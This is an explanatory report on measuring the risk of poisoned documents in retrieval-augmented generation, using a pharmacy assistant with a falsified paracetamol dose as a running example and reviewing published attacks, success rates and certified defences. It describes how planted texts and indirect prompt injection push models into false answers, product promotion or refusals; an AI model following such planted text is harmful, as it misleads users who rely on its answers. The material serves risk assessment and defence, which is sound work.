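# Measuring the risk of poisoned documents in retrieval-augmented generation: conditional risk and deployment-level risk

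## How a poisoned document reaches an answer, and what can be measured on the way

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system answers a question by searching a collection of documents, called the corpus, and giving the passages it finds, called the context, to a language model, a program that writes text. The model then uses the question and the context together instead of relying only on what it learned in training. Organisations like RAG because they can change a document in minutes, whereas retraining a model is slow and expensive, and because an answer based on a document can cite it.

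Anyone who can get text into the corpus can try to change the system's answers. A poisoned document is one that an attacker has added or altered for this purpose, and it may contain false claims or instructions aimed at the model. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) presented what they describe as the first attack of this kind. They reported that it produced the answer they wanted on about 90% of questions after they planted five texts per question in a database of millions. That figure covers only questions the researchers had chosen as targets, in a database that already contained the planted texts. It does not measure how often real users get a poisoned answer, which can be far lower, or can be higher if attackers learn to fit their documents to the system.

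Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a health assistant on its website. Its corpus holds medicine leaflets, the chain's own advice pages and a copy of a public health wiki. Somebody edits the wiki so that one page gives the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult as 8 grams, double the usual limit of 4 grams. A customer then asks the assistant how much paracetamol is safe. This scenario is plausible. In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 225 combinations of corpus, retriever, query and targeted information and found medical question answering vulnerable to poisoning.

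### From the page to the answer

Before any customer asks a question, software converts the wiki page and every other document to plain text, cuts each into chunks of a few sentences or a section, and stores the chunks in a searchable index. The chunks usually overlap a little, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends, so that a sentence near a boundary keeps some of its surroundings. The system later considers each chunk separately when choosing what to put in the context. If a cut falls between the sentence that names paracetamol and the sentence with the false figure, neither chunk is much use to the attacker. If the figure falls in an overlap, the index holds it twice. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) treats chunk size and overlap as settings that can concentrate, dilute or repeat the poisoned content, and *Confundo* (2026) criticizes earlier evaluations for neglecting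 this step.

When the question arrives, a retriever scores the chunks against it and returns the k best, the "top k". Experiments often set k to 5 or 10. Retrievers compute the score in two main ways.

Lexical retrieval scores a chunk by the query words it contains, usually with a formula called BM25. Rare words add more to the score than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and matches in long chunks count for somewhat less. For the customer's question, "paracetamol" contributes most of the score and "how" almost nothing. If a customer types "acetaminophen", the American name for the same drug, that word adds nothing to the score of a chunk that contains only "paracetamol".

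Dense retrieval compares meanings, or tries to. An embedding model turns the query and every chunk into vectors, long lists of numbers, and its training pulls texts with similar meanings close together. In the notation of Zou and colleagues, the score of a text $T$ for a question $Q$ is

$$S(Q,T) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T)),$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and texts (sometimes one and the same model) and Sim is a measure of closeness such as the dot product or the cosine of the angle between the vectors. A dense retriever will probably connect the two names of the drug. Many systems keep both kinds of index and search them together. Under either method the fate of the planted page depends on how the customer words the question and on what else the corpus holds about paracetamol, and the attacker controls neither.

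A second model, called a reranker, often then examines the retrieved chunks more closely, reorders them and decides which ones to pass on. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes a fast retriever that searches everything, followed by a more accurate reranker that sees only the candidates because it needs more computation. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), the reranker also passes on fewer chunks than the retriever returned. In the product-search pipeline that Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, the reranker receives ten candidates and passes five to the model that writes the answer. A poisoned chunk ranked sixth therefore has no effect on the answer, even though it was retrieved. But the reranker can also lift a chunk from tenth place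 to second, so adding a reranker does not necessarily make a system safer. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) argues, against much of the attack literature, that a document can closely resemble the query as a whole and still drop out somewhere between chunking and reranking.

Finally, the model writes an answer. Suppose its context holds the wiki chunk with the false limit of 8 grams, two leaflet chunks with the true limit of 4 grams, and two chunks about children's doses. The model may repeat the false limit, give the true one, mention that the sources disagree, or decline to answer. Much depends on what else is in the context. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that most of 50 ordinary queries had fewer than three truly relevant texts among the top five, so the correct claim may have little support in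 the context even without tampering. An experimenter can also fill all five places with planted texts. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, objects that such a test shows whether a model follows what it is given, but not whether it can weigh conflicting evidence.

### What the attacker can do, and to what end

In the usual threat model, the attacker can write to the corpus and do little else. Zou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could plausibly edit Wikipedia, publish fake news or malicious websites if the corpus comes from the open web, or act as an insider in a company with a private database. Their attacker cannot read the rest of the corpus or access the language model, but in one version of the attack does know the retriever's inner workings. Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker cannot see the retriever but knows the correct answer. Korn's attacker writes each document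 for a particular question without knowing what sort of system will process it. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the attacker first ask the live system a handful of exploratory questions.

These attackers cannot change the user's query, the retriever or the model. *PIDP-Attack* (2026) is an exception, because its attacker also alters the query. A success rate from that setting is of little use to the pharmacy unless somebody can tamper with what customers type. Every reported rate depends on the attacker the experimenters assumed. An adaptive attacker, who designs the document for a particular pipeline or defence, can do better than one who writes it without that knowledge.

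The attacker's aim matters too, because it settles what counts as success.

- A false answer. The assistant tells the customer that 8 grams is safe. Most of the research concerns this case, with one target query and one wrong answer fixed in advance.
- An obeyed instruction. The planted text addresses the model and not the reader, for instance to make it send every customer to a certain website. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.
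- A promoted product. The assistant recommends a particular brand of painkiller. Yin and colleagues count a success when the target product appears among the model's three recommendations. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) includes brand promotion in its formal account of poisoning, even where the brand has nothing to do with the query.
- A blocked answer. The assistant replies that it does not know. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) an attack succeeds if the retriever returns the planted document and a query that the system could answer before goes unanswered.

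The categories overlap, since an attacker may use an instruction to promote a product. Even so, a system that resists one aim may be vulnerable to another. A model that declines to answer whenever its sources conflict will rarely state the false dose, but an attacker can easily stop it from answering.

### Three measures

The standard statistic is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested queries for which the attacker's intended outcome occurs. The definition does not specify which answers count as showing the outcome or which queries to test.

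An automatic check that looks for the attacker's target string, such as "8 grams", will count an answer as a successful attack even if it mentions the figure only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, therefore separate answers that merely contain the target from answers that endorse it. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) notes that the usual definition of attack success rate (ASR) scores a refusal as a failed attack, so a defence can reach an ASR near zero by refusing most questions. ASR also doesn't measure harm, since a wrong dose and a wrong opening hour each count once.

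The larger differences come from the choice of queries. Suppose the pharmacy's engineers copy the system, put the false page into the copy's corpus and ask 100 questions about paracetamol doses. The poisoned chunk reaches the context for 40 of them. The model gives the false limit of 8 grams on 30 of those 40. It also gives 8 grams on one of the other 60, by an error made without any poisoned text in its context.

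Conditional risk is the probability of the attacker's outcome given exposure, meaning that at least one poisoned passage is in the context. Here it is 30 out of 40, or 75%. The engineers could also have skipped retrieval and placed the chunk in the context by hand. This is a fixed-context test, which Yin and colleagues call "frozen context".

End-to-end risk is the probability that the attacker's outcome occurs, given that the poison is in the corpus and has to pass through the whole pipeline. The denominator is all 100 questions, which gives a risk of 31%.

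Deployment-level risk is the probability of the attacker's outcome over the questions customers really ask, given the real system's ranking and noise and a stated chance that the corpus contains poison. The engineers can't estimate it from the 100 test questions alone, because most customers ask about something other than paracetamol and, on most days, presumably nobody has tampered with the wiki. They would also need a record of real queries and an estimate of prevalence, meaning how often the corpus holds a poisoned document aimed at a given query or topic. End-to-end risk extends conditional risk to include the steps before documents reach the context, and deployment-level risk adds real traffic and the chance of an attack.

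The phrase "given that poison is present" causes much confusion because it can refer to the context or the corpus. For the same system, the risk is 75% given poison in the context and 31% given poison in the corpus. *Right Facts, Wrong Rule* (2026), in which each attack inserts several documents, reports both kinds of figure: the model made the intended error in 47.1% of all attempts, in 71.9% of cases where the retriever returned every inserted document, and in 39.3% where it returned only some. Even "present in the context" therefore covers a range of situations, and a conditional risk means little unless the reader knows how much poison was in the context and what else was there.

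The stray error among the 60 unexposed questions is a smaller difficulty, because papers differ on whether to count it. *GuardRAG* (2026) computes ASR over all evaluated queries, whether or not the retriever found the poison, which gives the engineers 31 successes. Zhao and colleagues count a success only if the planted document was in the retrieved set and the answer endorses the false claim, which leaves 30. Korn restricts the main comparison to questions that the system answers correctly without poison. If the stray question was the only one it got wrong on a clean corpus, the rate becomes 30 out of 99. The gap is trivial here, but it grows with the clean baseline, the rate at which the attacker's outcome occurs when the corpus holds no poison. An assistant that often gets doses wrong without poison could show an alarming ASR even if the attack had almost no effect.

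### Names in use

Researchers have not settled on names for these quantities. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and found that the papers use incompatible metrics and threat models.

To measure retrieval alone, *SilentRetrieval* (2026) uses "hit rate", Zhao and colleagues use "retrieval recall", and *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) uses "target exposure". *Vis-Poison* (2026), a study of planted images, uses "ASR-R", which is easy to misread because a system can have an ASR-R of 80% and never give a poisoned answer. Better retrieval also doesn't always make an attack more successful. In the experiments in *ToxicRAG* (2026), the documents that ranked highest were often not the ones that changed the most answers.

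"Conditional ASR", in Zhao and colleagues, corresponds to conditional risk. The "usage rate" in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which studies agents that store notes for later sessions, roughly corresponds to it too. That paper also reports how often the attacker gets a false note stored. "End-to-end ASR" is the most common name for end-to-end risk, although many papers just write "ASR". Yin and colleagues track "retrieval survival", "reranking exposure" and "generation success". They report generation success both with the context frozen and with the full pipeline running, so the reader has to check the protocol to know which risk the number estimates. *Reliability Stress Testing* combines several retrieval checks into one reliability score and includes a warning that the score is not the probability of a wrong answer. None of these measures includes the probability that anyone attacks, so none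 of them measures deployment-level risk.

Each number suits a different decision. Conditional risk helps engineers choose the model and write the standing instructions that go with every question. If the model repeats the false dose three times in four even with correct leaflets beside it, they might change the model, or have it state a dose only where two independent sources agree. End-to-end risk also helps them set up the rest of the system, from chunk size to the reranker, and decide whether the wiki belongs in the corpus. Deployment-level risk helps managers decide whether the assistant should go live, and how much to spend on vetting documents rather than on reducing its ordinary mistakes. A manager who mistook the 75% for a forecast might shelve a service that would have misled almost nobody. If an engineer kept an easily misled model because the deployment-level risk was tiny, the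 service would depend on the wiki staying clean, and a single edit could poison it.

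## The probability relation between conditional and deployment-level risk

The pharmacy's engineers measured a conditional risk of 75% and an end-to-end risk of 31% on the same system. The poisoned chunk reached the context for 40% of the questions, and 0.40 × 0.75 gives 30%. The remaining percentage point comes from the one error on a question where the chunk did not reach the context. Calculating deployment-level risk requires one more factor and an average over real traffic. Multiplying the averages of the factors can give the wrong result because the factors differ from question to question and often rise and fall together.

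### The formula

Take a single query q, say "How much paracetamol can I take in a day?" Let C be the event that the corpus holds a poisoned document aimed at q, let E be exposure, and let Y be the attacker's outcome, here an answer of 8 grams. Poison can reach the context only if it is in the corpus, so E never happens without C. The chain rule of probability then gives

$$P(Y \text{ and } E \mid q) = P(C \mid q)\; P(E \mid C, q)\; P(Y \mid E, q).$$

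Call the three factors π(q), e(q) and s(q), for prevalence, exposure and success. If w(q) is the share of real traffic that consists of query q, the deployment-level risk from poisoning is

$$R = \sum_q w(q)\,\pi(q)\,e(q)\,s(q).$$

Setting π to 1 turns this into end-to-end risk, and setting e to 1 as well leaves an average of conditional risks.

Suppose that 2% of the pharmacy's questions concern adult doses of paracetamol, and that the wiki page is poisoned 1% of the time, or between three and four days a year. Then R = 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.40 × 0.75, which is six poisoned answers per 100,000 questions. A service that answers 500,000 questions a year would give about 30 poisoned answers a year on average, all of them while the page is poisoned, at a rate of about eight a day.

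The closest published counterpart to this formula is in *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), which studies attackers who know neither the system nor its users' questions. The paper scores an attack by its end-to-end risk, defined as the probability that the retriever returns the planted document and the answer adopts its claim, averaged over plausible questions about the targeted fact. *MIRAGE*'s formula assumes the document is already in the corpus, so it has no counterpart to π, and the average excludes traffic on other subjects.

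The formula for R counts only outcomes that follow exposure. Yin and colleagues make the underlying assumption explicit: an attack can succeed only if the reranker passed the document on, and the reranker can pass it on only if the retriever returned it. That is reasonable for their shopping assistant, which picks from the products in front of it. It is less safe for questions of fact, because a model can produce a wrong dose from memory. If b(q) is the rate of the attacker's outcome without exposure, users will see that outcome at the rate

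$$P(Y \mid q) = \pi(q)\,e(q)\,s(q) + \bigl(1 - \pi(q)\,e(q)\bigr)\,b(q),$$

and the attack is responsible only for the excess over the clean baseline, π(q) e(q) (s(q) − b(q)).

In the pharmacy's test, one of the 60 unexposed questions went wrong, so b is about 1.7%. If the exposed questions would have gone wrong equally often on a clean corpus, the attack accounts for 0.40 × (0.75 − 0.017), or 29.3 percentage points of the 31%. The engineers could test this assumption by running the same 100 questions without the poison.

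Subtracting b in this way also assumes that poison has no effect unless it enters the context. But a poisoned chunk can take the last of the ten candidate places from a leaflet before the reranker drops it, which leaves the context without a good chunk. And if an assistant keeps notes between sessions, poison retrieved in an earlier session can affect later answers through those notes, so they have to count as part of the context.

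### Why the averages cannot simply be multiplied

An engineer will often have an average exposure rate from one experiment and an average success rate from another. It is tempting to multiply them. Consider two equally large groups of queries, with exposure 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and two ways in which success might match up with exposure:

| | Exposure | Success, case A | Success, case B |
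|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Second group | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Product of averages | | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| True risk | | 0.135 | 0.415 |

In case A the true risk is half of (0.9 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.9), which is 0.135. In case B it is half of (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.2), which is 0.415. The averages are identical in the two cases, so their product cannot tell them apart. It is about twice the truth in one and a third too low in the other. The missing piece is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together:

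$$\text{mean}(e \cdot s) = \text{mean}(e)\cdot\text{mean}(s) + \text{Cov}(e, s).$$

Here the covariance is −0.14 in case A and +0.14 in case B.

Either sign is plausible in a real corpus. If the pharmacy has almost nothing on some rarely used medicine, few other pages will compete with a poisoned page on it for a place in the context, and few will contradict it once it is there. Exposure and success are then both high, as in case B. Case A could arise where a poisoned page ranks well but is retrieved alongside a clear official leaflet.

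The results of Chen and colleagues contain an example of the second kind. They ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections, covering biomedical literature, financial reports and news events, and recorded how often the retriever returned the planted document and how often the answer then adopted its claim. For PARADOX, an earlier attack that they adapted to their setting, the retrieval rates were 13.3%, 6.6% and 66.0% when one document had to serve questions about many facts. When the document was retrieved, the attack succeeded 45.1%, 21.2% and 6.5% of the time. These percentages correspond to 60, 14 and 43 successful trials, or 117 out of 3,000, which is 3.9%. Multiplying the average retrieval rate (28.6%) by the average success rate (24.3%) gives 7.0%, nearly twice as high.

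The product of the averages is sometimes close to the true mean. For the paper's own attack, in an easier setting where each document targeted a single fact, the product is 76.2% and the true mean is 76.5%. But an engineer who has only the averages can't tell whether their product is close to the true mean.

Multiplying the exposure rate by the conditional rate is safe only if the conditional rate is pooled across trials. The planted PARADOX documents reached the context in 859 of the 3,000 trials (28.6%), and 117 of those 859 succeeded (13.6%). Multiplying 28.6% by 13.6% gives the overall success rate of 3.9%. The pooled rate weights each query by its exposure, whereas the plain average of 24.3% gives the news collection, with 660 exposures, the same weight as the financial one, with 66. In the invented example, the pooled rates are 0.27 for case A and 0.83 for case B, while the plain average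 is 0.55 for both. A pooled conditional rate from the same end-to-end run can therefore be multiplied directly by the exposure rate, but one from a separate experiment generally can't.

Both factors must also come from the same poisoned document. On the biomedical collection, again with one document used for many facts, Chen and colleagues found a maximum exposure of 48.9% and a maximum success rate of 46.8%, but in different attacks. Multiplying these figures gives 22.9%, while no single attack had a product above 18.8%. An attacker can trade one factor for the other. When the researchers put more weight on ranking well in their own attack, exposure rose but success fell from 79.9% to 67.6%. An analyst who combines the worst figure for each stage from different papers may therefore be describing an attack that does not exist.

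### Forced and natural exposure

The success rate s(q) in the formula applies to natural exposure, where the retriever itself selects the poisoned passage for the context. In a fixed-context test, exposure is forced because the experimenter inserts the passage. In the notation of causal inference, the fixed-context test estimates P(Y | do(E), q), where "do" marks something the experimenter brought about, while the formula uses P(Y | E, q).

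The two can differ because the retrieved passages are not a random sample of those the attacker wrote, and the queries that retrieve them are not a random sample of all queries. Suppose the engineers insert the false chunk by hand for all 100 of their questions and the model repeats the false dose on 60. Natural exposure was 40%, so they multiply 60% by 40% and calculate a risk of 24%. In the full pipeline, though, the chunk reached the context for 40 questions and succeeded on 30 of them, which makes the risk 30%. The calculation was too low because the forced test included 60 questions for which the chunk would never have been retrieved, and the model was harder to mislead on those.

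Most retrievers return the same passages every time for a fixed corpus and a fixed wording of the question, so e(q) is either 0 or 1. An exposure rate of 40% then means that the chunk reaches the model for 40 questions in 100. Forced results on the other 60 describe events that will not happen until somebody changes the corpus, the wording or the retriever, but they help show how the model would handle the chunk after such a change.

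The result of a forced test depends on the context around the passage as well as on the choice of questions. The experimenter chooses where in the context to put the passage and which genuine passages to leave beside it, and both may differ when the system retrieves the passages itself. Yin and colleagues tested the attacked product in a fixed list, where it was always present. When they ran the full pipeline on documents that had ranked tenth before the attack, about a fifth dropped out at retrieval, and the rest tended to end up lower in the ranking than in the forced test. A passage retrieved into a poor position may influence the model's output less often than the forced test suggests. Retrieved passages can also influence it more often, if they are the ones that match the question best and that the model therefore treats as most relevant.

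Some tests on live products also use forced exposure. Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 with web search on two false stories. To keep search-engine ranking out of the experiment, they added their staged page to the pool of pages the model could choose from. In both cases the model used the false details even though reputable sources were available. The test provides evidence about how the model evaluates sources, but it does not measure how often a search engine would return such a page.

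### More than one poisoned passage

Exposure so far has been a yes-or-no matter. But an attacker may plant several documents, and one context may hold none, one or many of them. Let m be the number of poisoned passages in a context of k, and let s_m(q) be the success rate when there are exactly m. The product e(q) s(q) then becomes a sum:

$$e(q)\,s(q) = \sum_{m=1}^{k} P(m \mid C, q)\; s_m(q).$$

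Medical researchers would call m the dose. Suppose the pharmacy changes to a more cautious model, which repeats the false limit 30% of the time with one poisoned chunk in the context, 60% with two and 90% with three. An attacker edits three wiki pages. For a typical question about doses, the context holds one poisoned chunk with probability 0.25, two with probability 0.10, three with probability 0.05, and otherwise none. The end-to-end risk is

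$$0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.10 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.18.$$

Exposure is still 40%, so the conditional risk is 0.18 / 0.40, or 45%. A tester who always inserts all three chunks will measure 90%, and multiplying that by the exposure rate gives 36%, twice the real 18%. In the study of wrongly applied rules mentioned earlier, success was nearly twice as high when the retriever returned every inserted document as when it returned only some, which suggests that gaps of this size occur.

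The success rate at a given m also depends on how many other documents the model reads. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the context from 5 to 10 and then 20 documents, with a single poisoned document in the biomedical collection, the share of cases in which the retriever returned it rose from 75.7% to 85.9% and then 95.1%. The success rate among those cases fell from 78.3% to 68.1% and then 62.8%. The two changes nearly cancelled, so the end-to-end rate stayed between 58.5% and 59.7%. Measuring only one of them would have made larger contexts seem more dangerous (retrieval) or safer (conditional success).

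Less is known about how s_m grows with m. Chen and colleagues report that their attack's success rate rose steadily as they planted more documents. They note that this result covers only reworded versions of the same claim, so it may not hold for planted documents that contradict one another.

### What a certified defence guarantees

Some defences come with a mathematical proof, which can seem to make this estimation unnecessary. The best-known is RobustRAG. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first defence with a certified guarantee against corrupted retrieval results. An ordinary system gives the model all the retrieved passages together, so a single poisoned passage can affect how the model treats the rest. RobustRAG instead has the model answer from each passage (or small group of passages) separately, then combines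 the answers using a rule that limits the influence of any one answer.

For multiple-choice questions, the system chooses the answer by majority vote among the retrieved passages. Suppose it retrieves k = 10 passages and the attacker can insert at most k′ = 1. The inserted passage pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine one, so the top nine genuine passages remain whatever the attacker writes. Say five of them lead to the answer "4 grams", two to "3 grams", and the other two to no answer. The winner leads by three votes, and one poisoned passage can add only one vote to a rival. In general, the answer is safe if the winner's lead among the k − k′ genuine passages is larger than k′. This proof doesn't depend on the wording of the poison, so it holds even against an attacker who knows the whole system.

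Free-text answers need more care, since "4 grams" and "no more than 4 g a day" would count as different votes. Xiang and colleagues therefore count keywords across the separate answers, or add up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word. The guarantee has the same form in every version. Let M(r, a) be a score for the quality of response r against the reference answer a. A defence is τ-robust on a query if

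$$M(r', a) \ge \tau$$

for every response r′ that the system could give after an attacker has inserted any k′ passages, with any content, at any positions in the ranking. For questions with a right answer, τ is 1 or 0, and the certified accuracy is the share of queries on which it is 1.

When one of ten passages from Google Search was poisoned, the researchers certified correct answers to 69 to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38% of short-answer questions, on samples of 100. These are worst-case figures. One version with a certified accuracy of 38% answered 72% of the same questions correctly under the two attacks the researchers tried.

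In terms of the dose formula, a certificate limits the damage for every m up to k′, but not above it. The guarantee is conditional, and how often the condition holds depends on exposure, which the proof does not cover. Certified accuracy fell as Xiang and colleagues raised k′, and reached zero when half of the ten passages were poisoned. They argue that k′ will usually be small in web search, because an attacker is unlikely to control all the top-ranked sites. That is plausible for a large search engine, but probably less so for a company wiki that any employee can edit.

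A single edited page can break the condition k′ = 1 if two overlapping chunks of it both reach the context. The main proof covers inserted passages, which displace the lowest-ranked genuine ones, but an edit to the wiki can corrupt a passage that already ranks first, a case Xiang and colleagues treat separately. They also point out that robustness is achievable only where useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones. Zhang and colleagues found fewer than three relevant texts among the top five for most of their queries, so two poisoned passages would rule out any guarantee of this type for those queries.

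Suppose the pharmacy finds that at most one poisoned passage reaches the context on 80% of attacked questions, and that its certified accuracy for k′ = 1 is 71%. Multiplying these gives 57%, but the product is valid only if the covariance is zero. The questions that attract several poisoned passages may be the ones the system could otherwise have certified. Without further information, the engineers can rely only on the lower bound of 0.80 + 0.71 − 1, or 51%.

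Later work has kept the conditional form. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which presents another defence with a proof, tests it by default with one poisoned text among eight retrieved (20%, rounded down). Because the researchers fixed the amount of poison, the results cannot show how often a real context would contain that much or more.

### Likelihood and impact in the NIST scheme

Security departments already use a similar scheme. The 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as typically a function of the harm an event would cause and the likelihood that it occurs. The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* illustrates the likelihood part with attackers who try to knock a website offline. The analyst estimates how likely such an attack is and how likely it is to cause downtime once it has begun. The analyst combines these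 estimates into an "overall likelihood" and assesses the impact separately.

For a poisoned corpus, the second estimate corresponds roughly to the end-to-end risk, e(q) s(q). The first is close to prevalence, π(q), but an attack can occur without raising π(q) above zero. This happens if someone edits the wiki and a moderator reverts the change before the system next copies the page. Prevalence therefore combines the chance of an attempt with the chance that the poison gets into the corpus and stays there.

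Neither R nor ASR includes impact. The pharmacy could add it by assigning each query a harm h(q) and summing w(q) π(q) e(q) s(q) h(q) over all queries. Questions about overdoses may account for most of that sum even if they are rare.

The likelihood of an attack also differs from that of, say, a power cut, because an attacker chooses the target. A diagram of the scheme in an overview from ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, lists capability, intent and targeting as properties of an adversary. An attacker who can test questions beforehand will favour those on which poison works. Prevalence will then be highest where e(q) s(q) is highest, so multiplying average prevalence by average end-to-end risk will underestimate deployment-level risk.

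This is a reason not to give the whole assistant one rating. NIST lets organisations express the factors in numbers, words or a mixture of the two. An analyst who rates the chance of attack "low" and the chance of success "moderate" for all questions at once has averaged each factor too early, before combining them, as in the example with two groups. Separate ratings for questions about doses, drug interactions and opening hours would keep most of the information.

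An analyst could decide which risks to rate by starting from a catalogue such as the one in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026). It contains 41 risks compiled from 43 publications, and a filter selects those that apply to a given set-up, based for instance on where the documents come from. Someone still has to estimate how likely each of those risks is.

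Those estimates go out of date. NIST warns that any risk assessment is valid only for a limited time, since systems and threats change. At the pharmacy, exposure can change whenever the engineers replace the retriever or add leaflets, and a single edit to the wiki can change prevalence.

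## Experiments in which the model is sure to see the poison

A fixed-context test leaves out search, so it measures only how readily the model follows poisoned text. For a question about paracetamol, the pharmacy's engineers might give the model the false wiki chunk along with four chunks from genuine leaflets. They would get the clean baseline by asking the same question with a genuine chunk in place of the false one.

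This design lets the engineers change one factor at a time. They can add a second poisoned chunk, replace a leaflet with something irrelevant, move the poisoned chunk from first place to last, or change the model. In a running system, these factors tend to change together. For instance, a new retriever changes which unpoisoned passages the model sees as well as whether it sees the poisoned one.

Many experiments that do run a retriever also come close to measuring conditional risk. If only exposed questions can produce the attacker's answer, conditional risk equals the attack success rate divided by the exposure rate, so the success rate approaches conditional risk as exposure approaches 100%. Several of the best-known success rates in this field come from experiments with near-total exposure.

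### Five planted texts for five places

Later experiments of this kind follow the design of PoisonedRAG, the 2024 attack by Zou and colleagues. The experimenter picks questions with short, definite answers, typically 100 per dataset, and has a language model invent a wrong answer to each. The attacker plants five texts per question, all supporting the wrong answer, and the retriever passes its top five results to the model being tested. In the original experiments, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time against Google's PaLM 2.

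Later papers mostly reuse the same three datasets. Natural Questions and HotpotQA draw on Wikipedia, with about 2.7 and 5.2 million passages, and HotpotQA's questions often need facts from more than one passage. MS-MARCO has about 8.8 million documents from web search. Planting five texts for each of 100 questions adds 500 texts, which is under 0.02% of the Natural Questions collection. But the planted texts follow the wording of the exact questions the experimenter will ask, so few genuine passages can outrank them, even in a collection this large. The experiments are therefore not a severe test of the attacker's ability to get a text retrieved.

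*PIDP-Attack* includes a rerun of PoisonedRAG in which the model was almost certain to see poisoned passages. The paper measures retrieval with F1, which combines precision (the share of retrieved passages that are poisoned) with recall (the share of planted passages that the retriever returned). Because five passages were planted and five retrieved, precision, recall and F1 all equal the poisoned share of the context. That share was 0.962 on Natural Questions, 0.998 on HotpotQA and 0.884 on MS-MARCO. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.8 of the five retrieved passages were poisoned, so the model usually saw no honest passage.

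These figures also give a lower bound on exposure. The average poisoned share can't exceed the share of questions with at least one poisoned passage, so exposure on Natural Questions was at least 96.2%. The lowest success rate among the eight models tested there was 80%. If the attack can succeed only on exposed questions, the conditional risk for that model lies between 80% and 83%. On MS-MARCO the lowest success rate was 77%, which puts the conditional risk between 77% and 87%.

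A retriever can still return the poisoned text when the question is reworded. When Zhang and colleagues paraphrased questions from Natural Questions, the retriever returned the one PoisonedRAG text planted for each question 91% of the time, down from 99% with the original wording.

Even with exposure this high, the success rate depends heavily on the set-up. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks on a common set of questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the default model. PoisonedRAG again filled 96% of the context on Natural Questions but succeeded only 62% of the time, whereas its success rates across the eight models in the *PIDP-Attack* rerun ranged from 80% to 100%. Zhang, Xin and colleagues suspect that differences in model settings explain why their rates are lower than the original ones. Scoring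 may also contribute, since the *PIDP-Attack* rerun checked whether the answer contained the target string, while the benchmark used a model as judge.

### What honest passages do

The same benchmark also tests how well the attacks work when more texts contain the correct answer, using two versions of each dataset enlarged with such texts. The table gives results on Natural Questions for PoisonedRAG and for a variant of CorruptRAG, an attack designed to make each poisoned text as influential as possible.

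| Version of the dataset | PoisonedRAG: share of context | PoisonedRAG: success | CorruptRAG-AK: share of context | CorruptRAG-AK: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 62% | 95% | 88% |
| Medium enlargement | 48% | 11% | 40% | 50% |
| Large enlargement | 19% | 3% | 17% | 20% |

Some of the fall must come from lost exposure, because on some questions the honest texts may have pushed out every planted one, but conditional risk also fell by more than half. In the medium version, PoisonedRAG's planted texts were present for at least 48% of questions, so the attack's success rate given exposure was at most 11/48, or 23%. On the original dataset, that rate was at least 62%.

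However, the context held both fewer poisoned passages and more clean ones, and these results can't separate the two effects. Separating them requires keeping the number of poisoned passages fixed while varying the number of clean ones.

The CorruptRAG experiments allow the attacker one text per question. With five passages retrieved from Natural Questions, the planted text reached the context 98% of the time, and the two variants of the attack succeeded on 85 to 97% of questions across four OpenAI models. PoisonedRAG, limited to one text, reached the context 99% of the time but succeeded on only 52 to 69% of questions. An older attack that optimizes a text only for retrieval reached the context every time but succeeded on 2 to 6% of questions. So even when exposure is about 100%, conditional risk can take almost any value, depending on what the passage contains.

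Zhang and colleagues then added correct passages as a defence, with GPT-4o-mini as the model. The success rate of single-text PoisonedRAG fell from 69% to 14%, while those of the two CorruptRAG variants fell from 97% to 80% and from 95% to 81%. Correct passages therefore protect much better against a text that merely asserts something false than against one written to discredit them.

Retrieving more passages doesn't necessarily weaken an attack. CorruptRAG did about as well when the context grew from 5 passages to 30, with still only one of them poisoned, probably because few of the added passages contradicted the poison. For most of the benchmark's Natural Questions queries, only one of the top five passages contained the correct answer, and going further down the ranking added mostly irrelevant text, which lowers the poisoned share of the context without contradicting the poison. In the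 pharmacy example, two more leaflets with the 4-gram limit would probably help more than 25 more passages about headaches.

### Counting poisoned passages

The effect of dose has to be measured within a single set-up, because comparing papers can give absurd results. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, five PoisonedRAG texts succeeded 62% of the time in the benchmark, and one text succeeded 69% of the time in the CorruptRAG experiments, as if removing four of the five poisoned texts made the attack stronger. The two experiments measured similarity between texts differently, and probably used different questions and prompts as well.

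*PIDP-Attack* compares success rates for different numbers of planted texts, although its attacker also alters the user's query. With five passages in the context, two planted texts were enough for over 95% success on Natural Questions and HotpotQA with the Llama and Qwen models tested. On MS-MARCO, success rose from about 30% with one planted text to over 90% with five.

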